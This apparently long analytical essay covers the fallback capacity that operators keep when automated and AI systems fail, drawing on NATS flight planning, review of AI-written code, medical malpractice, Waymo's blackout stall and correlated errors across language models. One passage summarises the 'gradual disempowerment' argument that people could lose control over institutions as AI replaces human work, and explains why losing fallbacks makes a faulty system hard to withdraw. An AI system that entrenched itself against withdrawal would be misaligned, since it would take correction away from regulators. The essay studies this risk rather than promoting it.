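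Such measurements work better for teams than for individuals. If a doctor finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 39%. A fall of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, and a manager who judged doctors on one such test would often blame the wrong person.

NATS can't safely cut off air traffic controllers' data for a test, but it could run a timed drill on terminals disconnected from the live system. Staff would type in that morning's real flight plans, and organisers would compare their entries with the automated processor's output. The drill should be unannounced and use whoever is on shift, because managers who know the date may bring in their fastest typists. It should also last as long as a serious failure. If staff enter 60 correct plans in the first hour but only 45 in the fourth, a traffic limit based on the first hour would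 let in 15 aircraft without data during the fourth.

Measuring an error rate takes longer than measuring speed. If staff type 600 plans in a drill without a dangerous mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* attempts with no errors is about 3/*n*. At 60 plans an hour, that would mean one dangerous mistake every three hours and 20 minutes. The operator would have to combine results from many drills, or include routine work it still does manually, before relying on a low error rate. Routine manual work also gives staff practice, but the Polish results are a reason to measure their performance rather than assume that practice has preserved it.

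The UK aviation industry held its first joint rehearsal for major failures in February 2025 and plans to repeat it every year, with a group of operations directors overseeing the programme, according to the CAA. The regulator's report gives no results from the first exercise. The CAA credits NATS's response to an incident on 30 July 2025 with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption, but does not say how much work staff did by hand. A rehearsal of incident management can improve decisions and communication even if nobody types a flight plan. To learn its manual capacity, NATS would need to add a typing drill and publish how many correct plans the staff on shift entered each hour.

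## What happens to the minimum when models far outperform people?

An operator can use a drill to measure how much work its staff can do by hand. Whether that is enough also depends on how much work the automated system normally does, and learned models can raise that amount far beyond what people can match.

In a *volume gap*, people do the same work as the machine but much less of it. In a *speed gap*, they can do the work, but not in time. In a *quality gap*, they finish everything on time, but each result is worse. Cutting demand works well for a volume gap, but it comes too late for a speed gap and doesn't by itself improve a poor result.

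### Volume: the same staff with ten times the traffic

If manual capacity in UK flight planning stays at 60 plans an hour while demand grows from 750 to 7,500 an hour, the fallback ratio falls from 8% to 0.8%, even though staff are no less able. The number of plans left unprocessed in each hour of a failure rises from 690 to 7,440.

Recovery would take about as long as it does today if the automated system's peak rate also grew tenfold, from 900 to 9,000 plans an hour. A six-hour outage would leave a backlog of 44,640 plans, and spare capacity of 1,500 an hour would clear it in just under 30 hours, compared with 27.6 hours today. An operator that tracked only its recovery time would miss that more than ten times as many passengers were waiting.

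Growth can also make the fallback unsafe. If each plan is one flight and 5% of flights need an urgent correction to their stored data every hour, 750 flights an hour would need about 38 corrections, leaving staff time for about 22 new plans. At 7,500 flights an hour, there would be 375 corrections, more than six times what staff can type. On these assumptions the limit is 1,200 flights an hour, when corrections take up all 60 entries staff can type in an hour. Above that, the fallback can't meet the safety floor for aircraft already in the air, even if the operator stops all departures.

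The operator could hire more people to keep the ratio constant. If traffic grew tenfold and costs rose in proportion, the 200 extra typists that NATS costed would become 2,000, at £107.5m a year. The cost per flight would stay the same, so growth alone doesn't make a constant ratio unaffordable. But NATS had already rejected the smaller roster, and 2,000 typists would be harder to train and coordinate, so the ratio would probably fall.

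Demand may grow to fill the new capacity. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) describes a "law of stretched systems", under which "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". When technology makes a task easier, organisations use the improvement to do more of it or to do it faster. Woods credits the idea to earlier researchers and cites a review of military equipment that was meant to ease the burden on its operators. Commanders used almost every advance to demand more from them. *Going Solid* (2005), an article on patient safety, applies the law to hospitals, which routinely work at the limits of their capacity.

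The "law" is a generalisation from case studies and gives no rate of growth. It seems most likely to hold where low prices or convenience create new demand. Doctors may order more tests when results come back quickly, but a faster laboratory doesn't increase the number of people who are ill. Runway capacity would stop UK air traffic from growing tenfold long before flight-planning software did.

Software has fewer physical limits. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. That would be a fallback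 ratio of about 3%. The figure is rough because the year is Sumner's own guess, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

He also writes that the team "never would've done" the manual version. If Claude had failed halfway through, the team would have kept the old code and continued fixing its bugs. So the project needed no fallback while it was under way, but people may need one now that they use the result. The developer Willison (2026) found traces of the new version in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

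Sumner had partly prepared for this. He told the models to keep the new code close to the structure of the old, partly so that his team could still maintain it. That preserves more manual capacity than a fresh design would. Even so, the change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need 63 working weeks to read them. Sumner relied instead on an existing set of tests with about a million checks, and on other copies of Claude that looked for mistakes. He reports that the move introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

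Human checking has also fallen behind output in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, its developers were submitting 3.1 times as many *pull requests*, or proposed changes to code, as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

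Percentages hide how much work the reviewers were doing. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer was doing about as much careful work as before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. By April 2026, that number almost equalled the company's entire output in early 2025. Automated reviewers now checked 84% of pull requests. If they failed, the company would have to release changes more slowly or release more of them unchecked.

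This did not appear to harm the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so most firms have probably seen smaller changes.

Evidence from elsewhere supports this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without explicit review. Each review of AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human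 review to approval.

### Speed: less time when people need more

When people take over from automation and can't handle the same volume of work, they at least have time to decide which work to drop. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) explains how automation could take that time away.

Its model compares the time controllers have after a failure, before aircraft come dangerously close, with the time they need to understand the situation and act. Safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time needed.

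Automation can shrink this margin by reducing the time available and increasing the time needed. If it lets aircraft fly closer together, controllers have less time to respond. If it also sends aircraft along individual routes instead of a few standard ones, the traffic becomes more complex and harder to keep track of. Controllers who are out of practice will be slower still. The Council drew a graph in which the time available falls and the time needed rises as automation increases. Where the time needed exceeds the time available, people can't take over safely.

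In an invented example, two aircraft fly the same route at the same height and must stay five miles apart. The one behind is faster and gains a mile every minute. If *s* is the spacing between them, *m* the minimum spacing, *v* the closing speed and *r* the time controllers need, then:

margin = (*s* − *m*) / *v* − *r*

| Case | Spacing | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
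| Before automation | 10 miles | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Automation packs traffic closer | 6 miles | 1 minute | 2 minutes | −1 minute |
| Controllers also become slower | 6 miles | 1 minute | 3 minutes | −2 minutes |

Spacing falls by 40%, but the time available for recovery falls by 80% because the five-mile minimum stays the same. A moderate gain in efficiency can therefore eliminate most of the recovery time.

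Flow restrictions can't help these two aircraft, which are already six miles apart when the system fails. To protect the margin, the operator has to keep aircraft further apart every day, before any failure. If controllers need three minutes and the operator wants one minute to spare, the spacing must be nine miles. The route could then carry 11% more aircraft than it did at ten miles, compared with 67% more at six miles. In a speed gap, the need for a human fallback limits normal service, and the operator gives up most of the capacity the automation could have added. An earlier volume from the same study, published by National Academies Press, warned planners against changes that would destroy the system's ability to recover from failures.

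Even very rare failures would not justify six-mile spacing, because rare failures are harder to notice and the time staff have to respond starts when the system fails, whether or not anyone has noticed. The National Research Council cites experiments in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation was consistently reliable, especially if they had other tasks to do. It also describes a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation gradually took it off course and the crew did not check their other sources of position. Unlike NATS's flight-plan processor, which stopped when it failed, a learned model could carry on producing plausible but wrong answers and give staff as little warning as the ship's crew had.

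The National Research Council called its curve for recovery time "plausible, but hypothetical", and it had no data to show where the two lines would cross. Automation can also raise capacity without packing aircraft closer, by spreading them out more evenly, and better displays can help controllers understand the traffic. The Council recommended considering systems that let controllers choose how much to automate, partly to preserve their manual skills. But spacing still limits the time available, so even a controller who had lost no skill would have only one minute in the six-mile example.

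### Quality: when the law may require the machine

A doctor with plenty of time may still diagnose patients less well than a model. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) considers what this would mean under US malpractice law, where courts compare a doctor's work with a standard of care.

They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better at a type of diagnosis, the legal standard of care will require hospitals to use it. A hospital that relied on a doctor alone would risk being found negligent if something went wrong. A doctor who overruled the machine would also take a serious legal risk. Hospitals would therefore leave more decisions to the machine, employ fewer specialists and train fewer new ones.

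At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor may add little or make the results worse, and the pressure to remove the doctor grows. Froomkin and colleagues worry that hospitals would then lose their means of finding the machine's errors. If it consistently misdiagnosed one set of symptoms and every doctor acted on its answer, there would be no records of a different diagnosis leading to better treatment. They call this dependence on a single method a "diagnostic monoculture". They propose that the standard of care require meaningful participation by a doctor, and accept that this would be expensive.

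Courts may not require doctors to use AI just because it gets better results. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor has a duty to use or rely on AI only if the institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to make an informed judgement about it. Approval would then be a natural time for hospitals to plan a fallback, because no doctor would have a duty to use the system before then.

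On either view, a doctor working alone during an outage might provide care that would have been negligent the day before, even though the same care might have been acceptable ten years earlier.

Say a model finds 95 of every 100 cancers on scans, and a doctor alone finds 85. Reading fewer scans can help close this gap only if the hospital uses the time saved to read each one more carefully, for example by having two doctors read every scan. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a cancer 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so together they would find almost 98 in 100. Real doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the gain would be smaller, and two readers would probably raise more false alarms. But a hospital that can halve the number of scans it reads may be able to recover some of the lost quality.

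During an outage, a diagnostic service could also ask patients to wait for the model to return. A doctor working alone misses ten more cancers in every 100 than the model does. If each week of delay harmed one cancer patient in 100 as badly as a missed diagnosis, waiting would be better than having one doctor read the scan unaided for any outage shorter than ten weeks. For a suspected stroke, where delay does damage within hours, the doctor should read the scan immediately. The minimum standard for diagnosis should therefore include a maximum wait for each kind of patient as well as a minimum accuracy.

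### Accepting less in an emergency

Medicine already has rules for working below its usual standard. *Crisis standards of care*, which US health planners developed for pandemics and disasters, apply when a hospital has far more patients than its staff, beds or supplies can handle. The hospital may then ration treatment and provide care that would normally be inadequate, to do as much good as it can with what it has. By the same reasoning, a doctor's unaided diagnosis during an outage is acceptable if the alternative is no diagnosis.

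A hospital that let its radiologists go because a model could do their work has caused its own shortage, which is a good reason not to treat a model failure as an emergency. If the hospital could claim an emergency whenever the model failed, it would keep the savings while its patients bore the risk. Foreseeability is a weaker objection, because earthquakes and pandemics are foreseeable too, which is why planners wrote the standards in advance.

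The law could deal with this by judging the doctor on what was possible that day and the hospital on how it had prepared over the preceding years. A doctor who worked carefully without the model would not be negligent, but the hospital might be if it had nobody left who could do that work. Ofcom likewise counted poor preparation against BT.

The lower standard should also have a time limit. After the Synnovis attack, laboratory services took about six months to recover fully. A hospital can reasonably say in the first week that it has to manage with the staff on shift, but by the third month it has had time to hire people or send patients elsewhere.

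### Four things that could happen to the floor

As models improve, the service floor could stay at the same number, fall as a share of demand, rise beyond what people can do, or disappear. The table shows each outcome for flight planning with demand at 7,500 plans an hour, assuming each terminal still handles one plan every seven minutes.

| Outcome | Floor, plans an hour | Share of demand | Terminals needed |
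|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays at the same number | 60 | 0.8% | 7 |
| Falls as a share, from 8% to 4% | 300 | 4% | 35 |
| Rises beyond human reach, to 80% | 6,000 | 80% | 700 |
| Disappears | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A fixed minimum makes sense when the essential work doesn't grow with the automation. If 20 flights an hour carry patients, donated organs or urgent supplies, a minimum of 60 an hour covers them whether there are hundreds of other flights or thousands. But those 20 flights might become 200 if regions closed their hospitals because cheap flights could take patients elsewhere, so an operator with a fixed minimum would need to recount the essential flights every few years.

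The share of work that people handle falls if nobody decides how large it should be. At the company He and colleagues studied, people commented on more pull requests than ever, yet the share with comments fell by almost half. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The share might still fall, but the company would decide how far. In the flight-planning example, halving the share to 4% would still let staff handle five times as many flights as today.

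Malpractice law could raise the minimum above what people can achieve, and so could a regulator that bases its standard on the automated system's past performance. Operators would then have to invest in a backup automated system, which is an advantage, but the rule could also forbid help that people can still give. If a hospital may read scans only when it finds 95% of cancers, its doctors must stop when the model fails, even though they could find 85%. The regulator could avoid this by limiting how often the hospital may fall below the model's standard and setting a lower minimum for care at those times.

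An operator can reasonably provide no minimum service for optional work, such as translating Bun into another programming language. But if the minimum disappears without anyone noticing, users may discover only during a failure that they have no service at all. An operator that gives up its fallback should tell users beforehand so that they can make their own arrangements. It shouldn't be allowed to give up the fallback where stopping would put people in danger.

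The minimum volume seems most likely to fall as a share of automated capacity, because a lower minimum does no harm until the next failure. The minimum quality is more likely to rise, since patients and courts can compare each result with what the machine would have done.

### When a system becomes too costly to withdraw

A fallback also matters when the system is working but people have reason to stop using it. A regulator might find that a model treats some patients unfairly, or the supplier might demand unacceptable terms. The regulator can't withdraw the model without something to put in its place.

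*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a broader political risk. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a sudden AI takeover. These institutions have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and participation. As AI replaces that work, they depend less on people, and people have less power to correct them. Any one company or country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage against its competitors.

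The loss of fallbacks could help keep faulty systems in service. For example, a transport system might have a fault that causes £3m of harm a day. While trains and older equipment can carry most of the passengers, withdrawing the system costs £2m a day, so the regulator withdraws it. Ten years later, the alternatives have closed and withdrawal would cost £20m a day. The regulator now leaves a system with the same fault running, because withdrawing it would do more damage than the fault does.

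This result comes from losing the alternatives, which raises the cost of withdrawal without making the fault any less harmful. If the harm and the cost of withdrawal both grew tenfold, to £30m and £20m, the regulator would still withdraw the system. A fallback therefore has some value even if the system never breaks down, because a supplier has more reason to correct a fault if it knows the regulator could manage without its product. The break-even calculation for NATS's typists leaves this value out.

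The argument that losing manual capacity weakens political control is theoretical, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. Societies already depend on electricity, yet a regulator can shut down an unsafe power station because others keep supplying the grid. Competing models could similarly make it easier to withdraw a faulty one, provided the others don't share the fault. A manual fallback with a ratio of 0.8% would give a regulator little bargaining power by itself.

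### When a lower floor is worth accepting

It can be reasonable to accept a worse fallback in exchange for a better normal service. Suppose a diagnostic service sees 1,000 patients a day. Doctors working alone make 20 serious errors a day, or 7,300 a year. With a model, the service makes 10 a day. The model is unavailable for five days a year, and the doctors have lost so much practice that they make 60 errors on each of those days. The service then makes 3,900 serious errors a year, including those made during the outages.

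The yearly total with the model is 360 × 10 + 5 × 60, or 3,900 errors. The fallback is three times as bad as the old service, but the patients as a group are much better off. If *h₀* is the daily number of errors under the old service, *h₁* the number with the model working and *h₂* the number when it fails, the share of days on which the model could fail before it did more harm than good is:

break-even share = (*h₀* − *h₁*) / (*h₂* − *h₁*)

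Here the share is 10 / 50, or 20%, so the model could be unavailable for 73 days a year before the patients would have been better off without it.

A rare disaster doesn't easily reverse the result either. A 1% chance each year of a 30-day outage in which every patient suffers a serious error would add about 300 expected errors a year, for a total of about 4,200, still far below 7,300. Some people would still reject the trade, because a month of universal failure could do damage that an average doesn't capture. Patients would lose trust in the service, and other hospitals might be unable to help if they used the same model.

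The example strongly supports adopting the model, but it does little to justify neglecting the fallback, because the hospital can use the model and still keep its doctors in practice. Suppose working without the model on seven other days a year keeps their rate at 20 errors a day. The hospital then has 12 days with 20 errors and 353 days with 10, for a total of 3,770. The practice days cause 70 extra errors but prevent 200 during outages, so there are 130 fewer errors a year.

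## What can serve as a fallback when people cannot?

Regular practice preserves skills that people already have, but it can't help a controller who has one minute for a task that takes two, or a doctor who was never as accurate as the model. When people can't serve as the fallback, the operator of a service can build a second automated system, keep a simpler one, arrange for the service to stop safely, or limit how much of the service depends on automation.

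### A second system of a different design

Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Some of these aircraft are too unstable for a person to fly directly. NASA's X-29, an experimental jet of the 1980s with forward-swept wings, needed up to 40 corrections a second, more than any pilot could make, so its backup had to be automatic too. It had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. The analogue circuits ran no program, so they would have kept working if a software fault had stopped all three digital computers.

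Airliners are more stable, so their pilots have more fallback options. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software from separate teams. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, and it switches itself off if the two disagree. If every computer failed, the pilots could still move the rudder with their pedals and tilt the tailplane with a hand wheel, through mechanical links. Airbus intended this reduced-capacity mode to keep the aircraft level while the crew tried to restore a computer. On the later A380 and A350, Airbus replaced the mechanical links with a small electrical backup that has its own power supply, so pilots flying in this mode now depend on electronics.

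Using different designs for the primary and backup systems protects against the kind of common-mode failure that stopped both copies of NATS's flight-plan processor, but someone has to write, test and maintain everything twice. Airbus can spread that cost over thousands of aircraft, and an aircraft in flight cannot wait for a repair. NATS had no obvious partner to share the cost of a second flight-plan program, and it could hold most aircraft at the gate while engineers fixed the first. These are fair reasons to prioritize radar and radio over flight planning when introducing diverse software.

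It is less clear whether a second program would have kept working on 28 August 2023. The CAA panel explains that the flight plan included a waypoint with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The processor matched the code to Deauville in France, and so calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. NATS's specification had covered duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the program. A second team working from the same specification might well have included it, but Frequentis Comsoft found this part of the code harder than expected, and a second team might have made the same mistake.

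A simpler remedy would also have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS was concerned that the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that setting a plan aside could corrupt later updates to the same flight. A processor could address both concerns by setting aside everything about one flight for staff to enter by hand, and stopping if several more flights caused the same error. This would protect against a single bad plan, but not against a fault that affected all of them.

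In its fourth recommendation, the panel asked NATS to review its policy on diverse software and explain, with evidence, which systems have it and which do not. The Civil Aviation Authority judged this complete in December 2025, but did not say in its progress report which systems have diverse software or whether the policy changed.

### How independent are two programs?

Engineers call the use of several separately written programs *N-version programming*. Usually, three or more programs run at once and the system uses the majority answer. Two programs are enough if a faulty one always stops, as NATS's did. But if a faulty program keeps running and gives wrong answers, comparing it with a second program shows that they disagree, but not which is right.

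The method works best when the programs fail on different inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million more.

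At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times.

The benefit was uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Because the overall average was 131 failures, the other 5,452 groups must have failed an average of about 416 times each, which is more than the average single program. An operator would therefore get either an excellent backup or almost none, and the screening test would be a poor guide to which, because a program that fails 387 times in a million has only about a 7% chance of failing any of 200 random tests.

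Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved without any failure from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different models to write the programs helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

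AI makes a second program much cheaper to write, which removes one of NATS's objections. NATS would still have to connect the program to its other systems and show that it was safe. The panel's account doesn't include the cost of this work, but the cost of the August failure suggests an upper limit on what is worth spending. If such a failure happens once in ten years and costs £75m to £100m, a second program that prevented half of them would be worth £3.75m to £5m a year to everyone affected.

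### An older, smaller or rule-based model

A service that relies on a trained model can keep another model ready as a backup. How different the second model should be depends on what has gone wrong. If the first has stopped responding, the best replacement is whichever available model does the job best, even if it makes the same mistakes. If the first is giving wrong answers, a replacement with the same weaknesses is of little use.

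Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and how 349 models answered another 12,032. When both models in a pair from the smaller group were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Both figures were lower in the larger group, at 42% and 13%, because most of those questions had more options.

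Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. An operator that replaces one leading model with another company's may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. (A correlation of 0 means one model's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 means they always err together.) Five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

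These figures give a rough idea of how much each type of backup would help. If the main model is wrong with probability *p*, the backup with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

P(backup wrong, given main wrong) = *q* + *ρ*√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) / *p*)

| Backup for a model that is 92% accurate | Wrong on all questions | Wrong where the main model is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
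| Another leading model | 8% | 60% |
| Small model | 34% | 45% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

For an ordinary outage, another leading model is the better backup. The small model corrects more of the main model's mistakes, but it does only slightly better than a coin toss and adds many errors of its own. Its errors differ from the main model's partly because it often guesses. Neither backup works well when the main model's errors have gone unnoticed, because the operator first needs some way to find the affected cases, such as checking a sample against known results.

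A vote among several models is not a reliable fallback. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but no choice among those 67 models would have solved any of the 17.

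An operator can at least measure how similar two models are before choosing one to back up the other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a method that needs no access to a model's workings. They compressed two models' answers together and separately. If the joint file is much smaller than the two separate files combined, the models write in similar patterns. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar patterns shared about half as many errors, after allowing for chance, as the pairs with the most similar patterns. The link was weak for individual pairs, so the method is better for drawing up a shortlist than for approving a backup. Before approving one, the operator should test both models on its own work and count the errors they share.

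A rule-based system differs more from a trained model than another trained model does. If a model that sorts emergency calls fails, for example, the service could use a fixed list of questions and send an ambulance to anyone who reports chest pain or trouble breathing. Staff can read the rules and see the reason for each decision. The service would send many ambulances unnecessarily, so it would need spare vehicles or have to make less urgent callers wait. It would also have to keep the rules up to date, which is easy to neglect when nobody is using them.

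### What a change of model leaves in common

Two very different models can still fail at the same time if they run in the same data centre. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose a shared cloud service causes a fifth of each model's outages. They will then be down together for about 18 hours a year, roughly 20 times as long, although neither model has become less reliable.

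An older model from the same supplier has this weakness, and the supplier may also withdraw that model or cut off the customer's account. A small model on the operator's own computers avoids these problems if the building has its own power. This is a good reason to keep one even though it is less accurate.

A second supplier may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who needs it, as neighbouring laboratories can when one laboratory fails. Some customers would then find their backup contracts useless, unless they had paid for reserved capacity. Automated backups can therefore need flow restrictions too.

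### Stopping safely

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

The cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the remote worker advises the car but does not take control of it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

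According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving much faster than usual and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Over the day, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo says some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic.

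In an invented example, 800 cars each cross ten dark junctions an hour and ask a remote team for confirmation at one in 20. The team receives 400 requests an hour but can answer only 300. After an hour, about 80 cars are standing in the road, rather than 100, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The team could keep up if the fleet had 600 cars, or if the cars asked at one junction in 50. The remote workers are a form of manual capacity, and the company can outgrow them without noticing as it adds cars, because there are few requests on a normal day.

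For a single car, stopping is usually a reasonable response to uncertainty, but many cars stopping at once causes problems for other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes some of the effects. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew, and one city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The hotline was the city's fallback for moving a stuck car, but the same event overloaded both the hotline and the handling of the cars' own requests for help.

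The two accounts differ on how often emergency crews had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city documented at least four and thought its records missed others. The city also warns that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. But most reports of problems came between 6 and 8 pm, which shows that suspending the service didn't clear the roads immediately.

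Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports him. Waymo had known since noon that traffic lights were out, and had begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. A rule that parked cars as soon as requests exceeded the remote team's capacity would have taken effect nearly an hour before the suspension.

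Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests from its cars. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This removes the bottleneck by removing some of the human checks. The safety of this change depends on how often remote workers had been preventing mistakes, but Waymo's filing does not include a figure for this. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), city officials and Waymo agreed at a March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

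A safe stop needs a safe place as well as a command to stop. A car needs a free stretch of kerb and enough working equipment to reach it. An aircraft in flight, a ventilator and an emergency telephone line can't stop safely, so they need a working alternative that starts within the time their users can survive without them.

### Limiting dependence

An operator can also act before the gap opens, by keeping normal volume within a fixed multiple of fallback capacity. If staff can handle *m* units of work an hour and the fallback must cover at least a share *f* of normal demand, then:

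maximum normal demand = *m* / *f*

If manual capacity is 60 flight plans an hour and must be at least 10% of the automated volume, the automated system can process at most 600 an hour. UK flight planning handles about 750 in a typical busy hour, so it would have to turn away 150 of them, or a fifth of its traffic.

Judged by volume alone, the limit would be a very poor choice. Staff would still process only 60 plans an hour during a failure. The number left waiting would fall from 690 to 540 an hour, but only because the operator would already have refused the other 150, as it would on every normal day. In any six busy hours without a failure, the limit would turn away 900 plans, as many as it would remove from the backlog of a six-hour outage.

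The better argument for a limit is that it changes what the operator builds. Under the limit, NATS would need a manual capacity of 75 plans an hour to carry 750, which means nine terminals instead of seven. Its estimate for 200 extra staff implies that the additional 15 plans an hour would cost £240,000 to £300,000 a year. Almost any operator would rather pay that than lose a fifth of its traffic. If demand rose to 7,500 plans an hour, NATS would need 88 terminals and would spend roughly £11m to £14m a year more than today. The fallback would then grow in proportion to the service, provided that a team of that size could type accurately.

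A limit also preserves alternatives outside the service. Travellers who can't get a flight take trains, which keeps the trains running for when flights stop. And a limit on volume can keep urgent work, such as corrections for aircraft already in the air, to an amount that staff can handle.

The lost benefit can be much larger when people have no good alternative. Suppose a diagnostic model can see 1,000 patients a day and the doctors could see 60 without it. A 10% floor would cap the service at 600 and turn away 400 patients a day. If one in 100 of them had a serious illness that only the model would have found in time, the cap would harm 1,460 people a year to prepare for a few days of outage. In this case the operator should admit the patients and spend its money on a second model or more doctors.

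An organization could also have people do part of the work without turning anyone away. In a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day, doctors might read 100 of them unaided. If doctors find 85% of cancers, the model finds 95%, and one scan in 100 shows a cancer, the hospital would miss about 36 more cancers a year than if the model read every scan. It can avoid most of that harm by having the doctors record their own answers first and then running the model on the same scans. Patients benefit from both readings, and the hospital pays only for the doctors' time. The hospital also learns each day how well the doctors work alone.

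People who do some of the work without the model are more likely than a second model to notice a mistake that all the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. People's advantage would shrink if they had learned the job from the models' answers.

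San Francisco has asked California's regulators for a milder limit. It wants driverless-car companies to write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets, test them with the city if asked, and update them as the fleets grow. The proposal would not cap the number of cars. A regulator could make it stricter by approving each expansion only after a company had shown, in a drill, that its remote team and recovery crews could handle the larger fleet in a citywide power cut.

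The right option depends on whether people can't do enough of the work, can't do it fast enough or can't do it well enough. Many services will need two options, such as a simple backup that brings a car to the kerb and a safe stop once it gets there.

| Option | Volume gap | Speed gap | Quality gap |
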